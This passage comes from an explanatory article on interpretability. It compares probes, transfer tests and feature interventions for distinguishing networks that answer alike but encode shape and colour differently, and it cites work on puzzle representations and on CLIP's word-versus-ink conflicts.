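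That choice is the part of the task that most resembles attending to one property, so the low figure is interesting. The model may still have the information, because comparing whole vectors can miss a property that a probe could read easily. The results also don't show that the model uses the operation it represents so clearly. Mondorf and colleagues call the link to behaviour correlational and propose shifting a puzzle's representation towards a different operation to see whether the model then performs that operation.

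### Same answers, different networks

The four coloured shapes show why answers and representations can come apart. Here are five networks that all answer correctly when asked for the shape of a red square or a blue circle:

| What the network does | Answer for a red circle | Shape probe trained on red objects, tested on blue | Effect of changing only the colour feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discards shape, uses colour | "Square" | Fails | Changes the answer |
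| Separates both, uses colour | "Square" | Works | Changes the answer |
| Separates both, uses shape | "Circle" | Works | None |
| Discards colour, uses shape | "Circle" | Works | No such feature |
| Stores each object separately | "Circle" | Fails | Depends on how the feature was found |

Testing with the red circle identifies the two networks that use colour but doesn't distinguish between them, and they need different fixes. If the network separates both properties, training a new readout on all four objects is enough. If it has discarded shape, the earlier layers need more training, because no readout can recover it.

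The three networks that answer "circle" also need further tests. A probe for colour identifies the one that discards it, and the transfer test identifies the one that stores each object separately. (An intervention alone isn't enough for this, since it can give a memorised list perfect scores.)

These tests are most informative when they all use the same model, inputs and question. A probe might detect shape in a layer when the question is about shape but miss it when the question is about colour, as the results on question-dependent representations suggest. An intervention on ordinary photographs may also provide little evidence about pictures in which the properties conflict.

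Teker and colleagues combined several of these steps on CLIP. They measured its choices when a word and its ink colour conflicted, compared how strongly it represented each property, and then changed the image vectors. Changes along directions for the word reliably shifted CLIP's choices, while changes along directions for the ink had much less effect. CLIP may represent the ink more weakly, or it may spread ink colour over several directions, as *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence* found for colour in LLaVA. Replacing a whole subspace for the ink and scoring both cause and isolation would help decide between these explanations.
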